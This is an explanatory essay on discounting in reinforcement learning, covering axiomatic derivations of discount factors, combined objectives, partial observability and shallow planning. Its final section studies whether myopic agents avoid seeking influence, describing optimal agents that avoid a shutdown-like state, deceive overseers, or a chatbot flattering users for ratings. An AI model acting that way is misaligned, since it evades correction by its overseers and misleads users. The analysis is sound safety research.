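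The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they imply that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function U. An agent only chooses between prospects that begin in its current state, so we cannot learn from its behaviour how it compares different starting states. Pitis addresses this problem with a thought experiment in which the agent's designer compares prospects before knowing which state the agent will start in.

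The theorem is that U must satisfy

$$U(s,a\Pi)=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big]$$

where aΠ means taking action a and then following policy Π, and s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman relation with a multiplier Γ(s,a) in place of γ. The multiplier is positive, but it can be different for every state and action.

In the proof, the state and action are fixed. The left-hand side is the utility the agent assigns to each later policy before acting, and the expectation on the right is the utility it assigns afterwards. By dynamic consistency, both rank the policies, and all lotteries over them, in the same way. Two expected-utility functions with the same ranking can differ only by an added constant and a positive factor. Pitis calls the constant R(s,a) and the factor Γ(s,a). The argument treats each state and action separately, so it does not require the factors to be equal.

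To see what a varying multiplier means, suppose an agent trains or rests today and runs a race well or badly tomorrow. Tomorrow, the agent will value running well at 8 and running badly at 0, whatever it did today. The table shows how it values the four combinations today.

| Today | Runs well | Runs badly |
|---|---|---|
| Trains (R = 0, Γ = 1.25) | 10 | 0 |
| Rests (R = 3, Γ = 0.5) | 7 | 3 |

The agent cares more about the result after training than after resting. A constant γ would make the gap between running well and running badly the same in both rows. Yet the agent never reverses a plan, because it always prefers to run well.

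Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path and can jump down but not climb up. The agent's utilities for seven possible routes satisfy the axioms, but no three-state MDP with a constant γ can reproduce them. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit five of the routes give the low path a value of −30 instead of 100 and the middle path −20 instead of 0.

### Why the multiplier can exceed 1

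In the race example, training has a multiplier of 1.25, so tomorrow's result counts for more today than it will tomorrow. The only axiom that limits such multipliers is horizon continuity, which requires the effect of a change to approach zero as the change moves further into the future. An agent could forever repeat an action that always returns it to the same state, so such an action must have a multiplier below 1.

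The multiplier can stay above 1 for a while if the agent eventually reaches states where it is below 1. With Γ = 1.1 for ten steps and 0.9 on every later step, the weights rise to 2.6, then decline, and sum to about 42. If the agent leaves a state with probability one half on each step, Γ can be 1.5 there, because the expected weight remaining in the state is multiplied by 0.75 on each step. The weights would grow without limit in a run that never left, but such a run has probability zero.

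Earlier derivations by Meyer and Epstein reached almost the same formula but did not allow a multiplier above 1. They assumed that every sequence of outcomes has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. Repeating a step with a multiplier above 1 enough times would break the bound. Pitis replies that a rational agent need not have preferences about sequences that cannot happen. For example, a chess player need not evaluate a game in which White makes the same opening pawn move on every turn. This reply is good where the rules of the problem prevent repetition, which is also where horizon continuity allows large multipliers.

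### Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask when a goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards, each depending only on the latest observation and action. They start from preferences over finite histories of observations and actions, and over lotteries on such histories. This suits a POMDP because the agent can see everything its preferences depend on.

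"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" adds an axiom called temporal γ-indifference to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Let x be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let A and B be two continuations. The axiom requires that placing x before both continuations multiplies the difference in their desirability by a number γ(x) between 0 and 1 that is the same for every A and B.

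They express this without mentioning utility. If γ(x) is 0.9, the agent must be indifferent between these lotteries:

- a 52.6% chance of x followed by A, and otherwise B immediately;
- a 52.6% chance of x followed by B, and otherwise A immediately.

The percentage is 1/(1+γ(x)), so in principle one could measure γ(x) by adjusting the chances until the agent is indifferent. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they have a utility function of the form

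$$u(x\cdot h)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(h)$$

where x·h is the step x followed by history h. The preferences fix γ(x), and they fix the rewards up to a positive scale factor. If γ(x) is 1 everywhere, the agent maximises its total reward, and if γ(x) is a constant below 1, it discounts geometrically. Where γ(x) is 0, nothing after that step counts, as at the end of an episode.

The axiom itself limits the multiplier to at most 1. Bowling and colleagues compare this axiom with a simpler condition by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, under which the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers x followed by A to x followed by B. This condition is close to Koopmans's stationarity, extended to lotteries. Together with the first four axioms, it gives the same formula without the upper limit, so the multiplier can exceed 1 here too.

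Some sensible goals violate the axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximize profit while keeping expected energy use to at most 1. Plan A earns 1 and uses no energy, and plan B earns 3 and uses 2, so the company prefers A because B exceeds the limit. If the company instead tosses a fair coin and carries out its plan only on heads, otherwise doing nothing, B earns 1.5 on average and uses 1, while A earns only 0.5. The company now prefers B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues treat such cases as outside the scope of their theorem, so the theorem does not show that the company is irrational or give it a reason to drop the limit.

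### Multipliers that depend on a hidden state

Basing γ(x) on what the agent observes avoids a problem that arises if the multiplier depends on the hidden state. Suppose the state is equally likely to be A or B and never changes. Today's step has a multiplier of 0.9 in state A and 0.3 in state B. Tomorrow, having learned nothing new, the agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 in state A and one that pays 2 in state B.

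Today, the bet on A is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 and the bet on B is worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.30, so the agent plans to bet on A. Tomorrow, with the same belief, the bets on A and B are worth 0.5 and 1, so the multiplier has led the agent to reverse its plan and bet on B.

If the multipliers are chances that the process continues, no reversal occurs. An agent that finds the process still running has evidence for state A, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.75. The two bets are then worth 0.75 and 0.50, which agrees with the plan. If the multipliers express a preference, the agent can avoid the reversal only by carrying forward the same adjusted weights of 0.75 and 0.25, even though they differ from its beliefs. With a constant γ, the adjustment cancels and the agent needs only its ordinary belief.

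### Combining objectives with different discount factors

An agent may serve several people, or have several aims, that call for different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the problem this can cause with an agent that chooses between work and play. Each step of play gives a reward of 0.5, discounted with γ = 0.5, and each step of work gives a reward of 0.3, discounted with γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two values.

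| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans. The combined objective is time-inconsistent even though each objective is time-consistent by itself.

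The theorem shows that no cleverer weighting avoids the problem. Suppose that each objective and the combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency. Suppose also that the combination is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. By a result of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights $c_1$ and $c_2$. Now compare two continuations whose values differ by $D_1$ under one objective and $D_2$ under the other. Before the next step, the combined difference is $c_1\gamma_1D_1+c_2\gamma_2D_2$. For the combination to have a discount factor of its own, this must satisfy

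$$c_1\gamma_1D_1+c_2\gamma_2D_2=\gamma\,(c_1D_1+c_2D_2)$$

for every $D_1$ and $D_2$. Setting $D_2$ to zero gives γ = γ₁, and setting $D_1$ to zero gives γ = γ₂. If both objectives have non-zero weight, their discount factors must be equal. The same argument applies when the multipliers depend on the state and action, so that extra freedom does not help.

The agent can keep to its plan by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, it multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount factor. In the example, play has weight 0.5 tomorrow and work has weight 0.9. Working forever is then worth 2.70 and playing once more is worth 2.68, so the agent works as planned. The combined reward is no longer Markovian in the original state, because the same action earns different amounts after different histories. Adding one number per objective to the state makes it Markovian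 again. When the discount factors are constant, these numbers depend only on the date.

Combining objectives with different discount factors also produces age-dependent discounting. If two objectives reward the same events but use γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, their average weights are 1, 0.7, 0.53, 0.427 and so on. The ratio of each weight to the one before rises toward 0.9, so the more patient objective eventually dominates. Averaging γ^t uniformly over all discount factors between 0 and 1 gives exactly 1/(1+t), the hyperbolic rule. The combination is consistent if the agent attaches these weights to fixed dates, but not if it restarts the list at every step.

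With fixed dates, the agent's preferences at the first step continue to govern its later choices. After ten steps, play has about 0.3% of the weight of work, even if the agent or the people it serves now care about play as much as they did at the start. Pitis regards this as a strong case against using dynamic consistency to settle a policy for the distant future, and proposes letting the influence of old weights fade gradually. In one numerical example, the agent's taste for constant play changes over ten steps into a taste for playing once every ten steps. With a slow fade, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every ten steps. Judged by the agent's preferences at the first step, this plan has a value of 3.198, against 3.200 for following the original plan for ever. Giving up strict consistency therefore loses very little by those preferences in this case, because they give the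 distant future almost no weight.

### Why the arguments leave γ open

Together, the consistency and delay premises imply that discounting must be geometric, and the axioms imply that each step must multiply later utility by some factor. Neither result determines the value of γ. Agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.999 are equally time-consistent, and both satisfy all of Pitis's axioms. When objectives are combined with changing weights, the discount factor of the combination is also undetermined, because rescaling the weights can offset a change in it.

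Even an agent whose multipliers vary can be given a constant γ of any size below 1, if all that matters is its best policy. Pitis proves in the 2019 paper that for every such γ there is exactly one reward function that reproduces the agent's optimal values for every state and action. It is

$$R(s,a)=U^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^*(s')\big]$$

where $U^*$ is the utility of acting optimally from then on. This extends the earlier result about changing the γ of an MDP to preferences that need not have a constant discount factor at all.

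The constant-γ version can give the wrong values to policies that are not optimal. In the race example with γ = 0.9, the formula gives training a reward of 2.8 and resting a reward of −0.2. If the agent then runs well, training is worth 10 and resting 7, as before. If it runs badly, training is worth 2.8 and resting −0.2, but the agent's own utilities are 0 and 3. An agent that expects to run badly should therefore rest, but training has the higher value in the constant-γ model for every γ.

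The value of γ has to come from the agent's preferences or from facts about its situation, such as an interest rate. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent that can freely borrow and lend at a rate i per step will discount money by 1/(1+i) per step. With yearly steps, this gives γ = 0.952 at 5% interest and 0.909 at 10%. Small differences matter when γ is close to 1. For example, raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless stream of rewards by 11%.

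## Discounting when memory or knowledge is limited

A belief state assigns a probability to every hidden state, and updating it correctly requires an accurate model. Many agents lack the memory or knowledge for this, so they act on the last few observations or on a model estimated from data. Geometric discounting then loses some of its convenient properties, and the best γ for planning may differ from the γ that defines the agent's objective.

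### Policies without memory

A memoryless policy chooses each action, possibly at random, using only the latest observation. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that such policies can do fairly well in many partially observable problems. But finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how much return an agent can lose by having no memory. In one example, two hidden states look the same to the agent. Action A always leads to the first state and action B to the second. The agent receives a reward when it changes state and a penalty of the same size when it stays. The table gives the discounted return for γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1.

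| Policy | What the agent must remember | Return from the worse start | Return from the better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | nothing | −10 | −8 |
| Toss a coin on every step | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | its last action | 8 | 10 |

An agent that sees the state never needs to randomise, but in this example tossing a coin does better than either fixed choice, and remembering one action does better still. Multiplying the reward and the penalty by 1,000 multiplies these gaps by 1,000, so the loss from forgetting can be arbitrarily large.

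Singh and colleagues also prove that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting point. Their proof uses a problem with four states and three observations, and the following problem has the same structure. An agent repeatedly crosses a hall. It sees whether it is at the left or the right door, but once inside, it cannot tell which door it used. In the hall it presses button A, which pays 1 if it came through the left door, or button B, which pays 1 if it came through the right door. It then returns to the left door with probability 1/4 and to the right door with probability 3/4. With γ = 0.5, the two simplest policies have these values:

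| Starting state | Always press A | Always press B |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0.542 | 0.125 |
| Right door | 0.042 | 0.625 |
| Hall, after the left door | 1.083 | 0.250 |
| Hall, after the right door | 0.083 | 1.250 |

Pressing A is better for an agent that starts on the left, and B for one that starts on the right. Randomising raises one value only by lowering the other. An agent that remembered the door would press the correct button every time and do best from all four states, so the conflict comes entirely from the lack of memory.

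Raising γ above about 0.816 removes the conflict. Always pressing B is then best from every state, because later crossings, most of which start on the right, have enough weight. If the two doors were equally likely, the conflict would remain at every γ between 0 and 1.

Forgetting also affects the discounted values an agent learns. Singh and colleagues show that TD(0), a standard learning rule, can converge to the wrong values when states are hidden. TD(0) estimates the value of an observation from the next reward and the estimated value of the next observation. In the hall problem, both doors lead to the same observation with no immediate reward, so TD(0) must give them the same value. For the policy that always presses B, that value is 0.5, although the true values are 0.125 and 0.625. The estimate is correct only as an average over the two doors, weighted by how often the agent uses each.

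### Whether discounting defines an objective

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, make a general argument from such conflicts. They consider continuing problems, in which the agent acts indefinitely instead of restarting after each episode. An optimal policy for such a problem is usually defined as one with the highest discounted value in every state. Bellman and Dreyfus proved that such a policy exists when the agent sees the state and can use any policy.

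In practice, an agent can represent only some policies. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters cannot assign an arbitrary action to each of a trillion states, just as a memoryless policy cannot act differently in the two halves of the hall. The best policy overall may then be unavailable, and among the rest, different policies may be best in different states. Naik and colleagues conclude that the "best representable policy" has no clear meaning until someone defines a single score for each policy.

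The examples do not prove the general expectation that no single memoryless policy will be best from every state. In the hall problem with γ = 0.9, one memoryless policy is. But this is not guaranteed in general, so it is reasonable to require a score for comparing policies.

An obvious score is the average of the discounted values over all states. If the weight on each state is the share of time that the policy spends there in the long run, γ makes no difference to the ranking. To prove this, let $d_\pi(s)$ be that share under policy π, and assume that it does not depend on where the agent starts. The shares stay the same from one step to the next:

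$$d_\pi(s')=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,P_\pi(s,s')$$

For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is

$$V^\pi_\gamma(s)=r_\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s,s')\,V^\pi_\gamma(s')$$

Multiply the second equation by $d_\pi(s)$ and add over all states. The rewards add up to the average reward $g^\pi$. By the first equation, the last term becomes γ times the same weighted average of values that stands on the left. Therefore

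$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V^\pi_\gamma(s)=g^\pi+\gamma\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V^\pi_\gamma(s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V^\pi_\gamma(s)=\frac{g^\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* credits this identity to the 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues. The identity also holds when states are hidden, because a memoryless policy still produces fixed transition probabilities between states.

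In the hall problem, the agent spends 1/8 of its time in each of the two left-hand states and 3/8 in each of the two right-hand ones. With these weights, the values in the table average 0.25 for always pressing A and 0.75 for always pressing B. Dividing the two policies' average rewards, 0.125 and 0.375, by 1 − γ = 0.5 gives the same results. A different γ would multiply both weighted averages by the same factor.

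The result holds because an agent whose starting state is drawn from its policy's long-run state distribution expects the same reward, $g^\pi$, on every step. If rewards are weighted by delay, their expected weighted sum is therefore $g^\pi$ times the sum of the weights. Naik and colleagues point out that the result thus covers every such discounting rule whose weights have the same finite sum at every state. It does not cover hyperbolic discounting, whose weights add up to infinity.

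The identity holds even at γ = 0, where the score counts only immediate rewards. The score still reflects the later effects of actions, because the weights $d_\pi$ change with the policy. If a policy gives up reward in one state to spend more time in higher-reward states, the change in weights adds to its score.

### Why a greedy choice still depends on γ

A method based on discounted values can fail to maximise average reward for some values of γ. Naik and colleagues show this with a problem that has only one real choice. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 five steps later. The agent eventually comes back and chooses again.

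Suppose both routes take six steps to return to the choice, so going right earns twice as much in the long run. A greedy agent, which takes whichever action has the higher discounted value at the moment of choice, compares 1 with 2γ^5. It goes right only if γ is above about 0.871, the critical discount factor for a single choice between the same rewards. The table shows the two routes at γ = 0.8.

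| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted value at the choice | 1.36 | 0.89 |
| Discounted value averaged over the whole loop | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Average reward per step | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The greedy agent uses the first row and goes left. The average in the second row also includes the value from later points on each route. For example, one step before the reward of 2, following the right-hand route is worth 2.71. The agent discounts this later advantage when it chooses, but the average weights every point on the loop equally.

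A method that estimated discounted values and then maximised their long-run average would find the right-hand policy at any γ. Naik and colleagues note that γ would then be a tuning parameter that affects the calculation but not the goal. Common learning methods such as Q-learning instead choose actions greedily, so γ changes which problem they solve. Raising γ far enough would fix this example, but many learning methods become unstable as γ approaches 1.

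### Judging a policy from its starting belief

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper, "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", is too strong, because a discounted problem with a fixed starting belief is an optimisation problem. Each policy has a single value, $V^\pi(b_0)$, so any two policies can be compared, whether or not the agent has memory. In the hall problem with γ = 0.5, always pressing A is better than always pressing B if the chance of starting at the left door is above 7/12, and worse if it is below.

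Naik and colleagues reject this objective for continuing problems because they think it gives too much weight to the beginning of the agent's life. The agent may never revisit its starting states, and those states may be nothing like the ones where it spends most of its time. They therefore see little sense in judging a long-lived agent by the short-term reward it collects near where it started.

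This objection concerns what the objective values, and its force depends on where γ comes from. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* distinguishes inherent discounting, where γ describes something real such as an interest rate or a risk of breakdown, from artificial discounting, where the designer adds γ to make the mathematics work. If the process has an even chance of ending after every step, the first few steps matter most, and an agent that starts at the left door should press A. If the designer chose γ = 0.5 only to keep the sums finite, the same policy gives up reward over most of the agent's life for the sake of its first crossing.

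Limited memory creates another difficulty for the starting-belief objective. Suppose the agent starts at the left door with γ = 0.5 and commits to pressing A. When it reaches the right door, it would prefer to switch to B for good, even though its discount factor is constant and it has learned nothing unexpected. Pressing A on the first crossing and B on all later ones would be worth 0.625 from the start, instead of 0.542. But a memoryless policy cannot express this plan, because the agent would have to remember whether it had already crossed.

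The proof that a stationary policy is enough relies on the belief containing everything relevant in the history. Observations may leave some of this out, so the best policy based on them can depend on the time step, as Singh and colleagues observe. Constant discounting keeps the agent's preferences consistent over time, but a restricted policy may still prevent the agent from acting on them.

### Planning with a lower γ than the one that counts

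An agent with plenty of memory may still have a poor model. It then helps to distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which is used to judge the results, from the planning discount factor, which the agent uses to compute its plan. If the model and the computation are exact, planning with a γ lower than the evaluation γ cannot improve the policy. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that when the agent has estimated its model from data, a lower planning γ can give a better policy, even when judged by the higher evaluation γ.

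Their explanation treats the planning γ like a limit on the complexity of a statistical model. Suppose the agent knows the rewards but has to estimate the transition probabilities. With γ = 0, errors in these estimates can't change its choice. With a higher γ, more policies could look best under some set of estimated transitions, so errors can lead the agent to more wrong policies. Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of policies that could look best never falls as γ rises, and they use this number to bound the loss. A low planning γ thus prevents some mistakes, much as fitting a straight line to noisy data avoids a curve that follows the noise.

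A small example shows both the benefit and the drawback. An agent chooses once between a familiar action, which gives an immediate reward of 1, and an alternative, which gives no immediate reward. Either action then puts the agent permanently in a good region, where it receives 1 on every later step, or a bad region, where it receives 0. The familiar action leads to the good region half the time. The agent does not know either action's chance of leading there, so it estimates both from ten past trials of each action and chooses as if the estimates were exact.

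The alternative is useful if it leads to the good region 70% of the time. If it leads there half the time, like the other choice, the agent gives up a reward of 1 without improving its chance of getting there. The table gives the chance that the agent chooses wrongly.

| Planning γ | One useless alternative | Ten useless alternatives | One useful alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
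| 0.8 | 13% | 47% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 68% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 41% | 85% | 24% |

With γ = 0.99, an agent switches if the alternative's estimated chance is better by just over 1 percentage point, and ten trials very often produce a gap that large by luck. With more alternatives, at least one is likely to have had a lucky run. A lower γ requires a larger gap, which protects the agent from switching because of luck but also makes it ignore real improvements.

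Missing a useful alternative is a more serious mistake than taking a useless one. Evaluated at γ = 0.99, the first loses 99 × 0.2 − 1 = 18.8 and the second loses 1. With a single alternative, planning at 0.9 instead of 0.99 therefore helps only if useless alternatives are at least about 19 times as common as useful ones. Whether a lower planning γ helps depends on how often an apparent long-term gain is real, as well as on how much data the agent has.

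*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* describes an earlier, related argument by Petrik and Scherrer (2008) that a lower γ can help when an agent only approximates the value function and rewards are rare. Lowering γ can then reduce the approximation error by more than it increases the error from using the wrong γ.

Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study the cost of a lower γ when the model is accurate. One of their bounds on the loss is

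$$\frac{(\delta/2)\,\kappa\,(\gamma_e-\gamma_p)}{(1-\gamma_e)\,\big(1-\gamma_e(1-\delta/2)\big)}$$

where $\gamma_e$ and $\gamma_p$ are the evaluation and planning factors. The number κ is the largest difference in optimal value between two states, calculated with the planning factor. The number δ, between 0 and 2, measures how much a change of action can alter the probabilities of the next state. If δ is 0, the agent cannot influence what happens next, and planning with γ = 0 loses nothing.

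The bound falls slowly as δ approaches 0. For $\gamma_e$ = 0.99, $\gamma_p$ = 0.9 and κ = 1, it is 9.0 at δ = 2, 8.3 at δ = 0.2 and still 4.5 at δ = 0.02. The bound on the loss is small only when actions have almost no effect on the next state.

### Evidence under partial observability

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extend this analysis to agents that cannot see the state. They evaluate policies using the Blackwell discount factor, above which the optimal policy no longer changes. They divide the loss from planning with a lower γ into bias, which remains even with a perfect model, and variance, which comes from model errors and disappears with enough data.

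They prove that δ cannot be larger for an agent that sees a summary of its history than for one that sees the state, provided the summary gives as much information about the current state as the full history does. Grouping states averages an action's effects over them, and averaging cannot increase the largest difference. When the agent's policy would still perform well on the true states, the result suggests that a short horizon causes less bias.

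To test the idea, Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to three next states, and rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. They grouped the states so that the agent saw ten, eight, six, four, two or one distinct observations. The agent acted on the latest observation and treated every state in the group as equally likely. With fewer observations, the Blackwell discount factors tended to be lower, and a short horizon caused less bias. With a single observation, γ = 0 was always enough.

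The last result holds because, if everything looks the same to the agent, no action can change what it sees next. In its simplified model, actions therefore affect only the immediate reward, though in the true problem they may also affect later rewards. In the hidden-switch problem of Rosenberg and colleagues, an agent that always treats "on" and "off" as equally likely expects 1/2 from harvesting and 0 from investing. It therefore harvests at every γ and never earns anything, because the switch starts off.

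By contrast, an agent with a full belief state has critical discount factors arbitrarily close to 1 in that problem. Partial observability can therefore lower the γ at which a simplified model's recommendations stop changing while raising the γ that matters in the real problem. The experiment measures only the first effect.

Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents on Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls or 500 steps have passed. They used PPO, a common learning method, with five discount factors (0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.98) and three levels of random noise in the agent's sensors (standard deviations of 0, 0.1 and 1). They trained ten agents for each combination and tested each from 100 new starting points.

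Without noise, the agents with γ = 0.98 did best. With moderate noise, a lower γ could do better, and with the strongest noise no agent learned the task. This supports the claim that the best γ for training can fall when observations get worse. It is less clear that model errors are the cause, since PPO learns a policy directly and does not plan with an estimated model. The tested discount factors are also far apart. The effective horizon jumps from 3.7 steps at γ = 0.73 to 50 steps at γ = 0.98, so the best value may lie in between.

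Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, find that long horizons can harm learning in another way. They trained agents on recorded behaviour to reach whatever goal they were given. The training goals were states that appeared later in the same recording, and a higher γ made distant states more likely to be chosen. At test time, a perfect planner gave every agent a series of nearby goals, so all of them faced equally easy steps.

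Agents that learned by imitation became much worse at reaching these nearby goals when their training goals had been more distant. Zhou and colleagues explain that many routes lead to a distant goal, so knowing the goal gives the agent little information about which action to take now, and it learns to pay less attention to goals in general. Agents that learned from rewards declined less, and some kinds of training kept performance high despite distant goals. These results give another reason why the horizon that works best in training can be shorter than the one the designer cares about, although they do not test planning with a wrong model.

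### Patient agents that appear to discount

Limited knowledge can also make an agent look impatient when it does not discount at all. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study an agent that values present and future rewards equally but cannot foresee exactly how good a future reward will be. It has a prior belief that rewards of this kind are normally distributed with mean μ and variance $\sigma_u^2$. It also imagines the reward at delay t and gets an estimate $s_t$, which is correct on average but has an error with variance $\sigma_t^2$. By Bayes' rule, its best forecast is

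$$\mu+D(t)\,(s_t-\mu),\qquad D(t)=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_t^2/\sigma_u^2}$$

The noisier the estimate, the more the agent relies on its prior. If μ is 0 and the true reward is u, the average forecast is D(t)u. More distant events are harder to imagine, so D(t) falls with delay and acts like a discount function, even though the agent has no preference for earlier rewards.

The shape of D(t) depends on how fast the error grows. If the error's variance is proportional to the delay, D(t) equals 1/(1+αt), which is hyperbolic discounting. Geometric discounting would require the variance to grow exponentially, an assumption Gabaix and Laibson call "heroic". To match γ = 0.9, the error would need a variance 1.9 times that of the prior at step 10, 193 times at step 50 and about 37,600 times at step 100.

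They prove that a researcher will mistake D(t) for the agent's time preference if the researcher knows the true rewards, sees only the agent's choices and assumes the agent has perfect foresight. If α is 1 per week, the agent's average forecasts reproduce the earlier example's choice between 20 now and 50 three weeks later. Most such agents would choose the 50 well in advance and the 20 on the day. Unlike a hyperbolic agent that foresaw this reversal, they would not give up reward to commit themselves to waiting, because they expect to know more when the time comes.

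Using a nonzero prior mean is another way to tell the two apart. The table shows the average forecast of three rewards for μ = 1 and α = 0.1.

| True reward | Immediate | 10 steps away | 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| −1 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

A discount factor shrinks the value of every distant reward towards 0. Poor foresight instead shifts the agent's estimate of a distant reward towards what it considers normal, which here is above 0.5. The agent therefore overestimates the reward of 0.5 by more as the delay grows, and eventually mistakes the penalty of 1 for a gain.

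Better information also reduces this apparent impatience, but it would not change a true time preference. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen. In a foraging task with the same timing, the monkeys hardly discounted at all. The difference is hard to explain with one fixed discount factor, but it does not show that poor foresight is the only cause of impatience. Gabaix and Laibson expect true time preferences to exist as well.

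The same ambiguity arises in a POMDP. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can take a reward of 1 now or open a box five steps away. The box holds a reward of 2, but the agent thinks it is equally likely to be full or empty, so it expects a reward of 1 from opening it. Discounted over five steps, that is worth 0.99^5 × 1, or about 0.95, so the agent takes the immediate reward. An observer who knows that the box is full, and assumes that the agent knows it too, would conclude that γ is below 0.871.

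## Whether a low discount factor keeps an agent from seeking long-term influence

Some researchers who work on the safety of artificial agents have proposed short horizons as a safeguard. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that gains lasting influence, or deceives its overseer, gives up reward now to get more later.
2. An agent with a low discount factor does not give up reward now to get more later.
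3. An agent with a low discount factor will therefore neither seek lasting influence nor deceive its overseer.

The blog post *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the idea with a button that, when pressed, gives the agent a reward of 1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button resembles a deceptive one, because both accept less now for the sake of later reward. The designer therefore wants the agent to press it. With a discount factor of γ per episode, the agent does so if 1 > 10γ, which means γ must be below 0.1.

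### Influence that costs nothing

The button makes influence costly by design. To see whether influence has a cost in general, one needs a measure of it. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

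Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

Suppose an agent can go left into a room it can never leave, or right into a room where it can stay or move permanently to a third room. Each room gives a fixed reward for every step the agent spends in it. If the three rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the left room has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such reward. The first room on the right has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. Both values are the same at every γ.

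How often an optimal agent goes right does depend on γ. In normalised form, going left is worth the left room's reward, and going right is worth (1−γ) times the first right-hand reward plus γ times the larger of the two. The chance that right is better works out as

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\frac{2\gamma}{3}=\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{6}$$

The table also shows a version with 999 rooms on the right, where the agent can move from the first of these rooms to any other in one step.

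| γ | Right is better, 2 rooms on the right | Right is better, 999 rooms on the right |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| 0.9 | 65.0% | 94.9% |
| near 1 | 66.7% | 99.9% |

If the left room stands for being switched off, a patient agent with a randomly chosen goal almost always avoids it when there are many alternatives. An agent with γ near 0 avoids it only half the time. A low γ thus weakens the tendency to keep options open, which is consistent with the safety argument, but it doesn't make the agent tend to prefer fewer options. Half the time, the room that leads to more options also pays more immediately, so the agent gains influence without giving up any immediate reward.

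The general theorem applies to any reward function, without requiring random rewards, and considers every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Suppose the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled. Under some further conditions on which states the agent can reach, the first action is strictly better in at least as many reassignments as the second. In the three-room example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 can be assigned in six ways. Going right is best in three of them when γ is below 1/2 and in four when γ is above 1/2.

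This theorem holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires. A second theorem applies to many more environments, but only to agents that maximise average reward. It implies that these agents tend to avoid any particular state they could never leave, such as "game over" in Pac-Man, provided they could settle in enough other states instead. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

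Both theorems concern optimal policies in finite problems with a visible state, so they do not directly cover POMDPs or trained systems. They also weight every reassignment of rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. More POWER does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to a POWER of 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for most goals.

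Deception can also bring immediate reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that gets high ratings by telling users what they already believe. Each rating rewards the answer just given, so lowering γ does not discourage the deception.

### Influence that is cheap or quick

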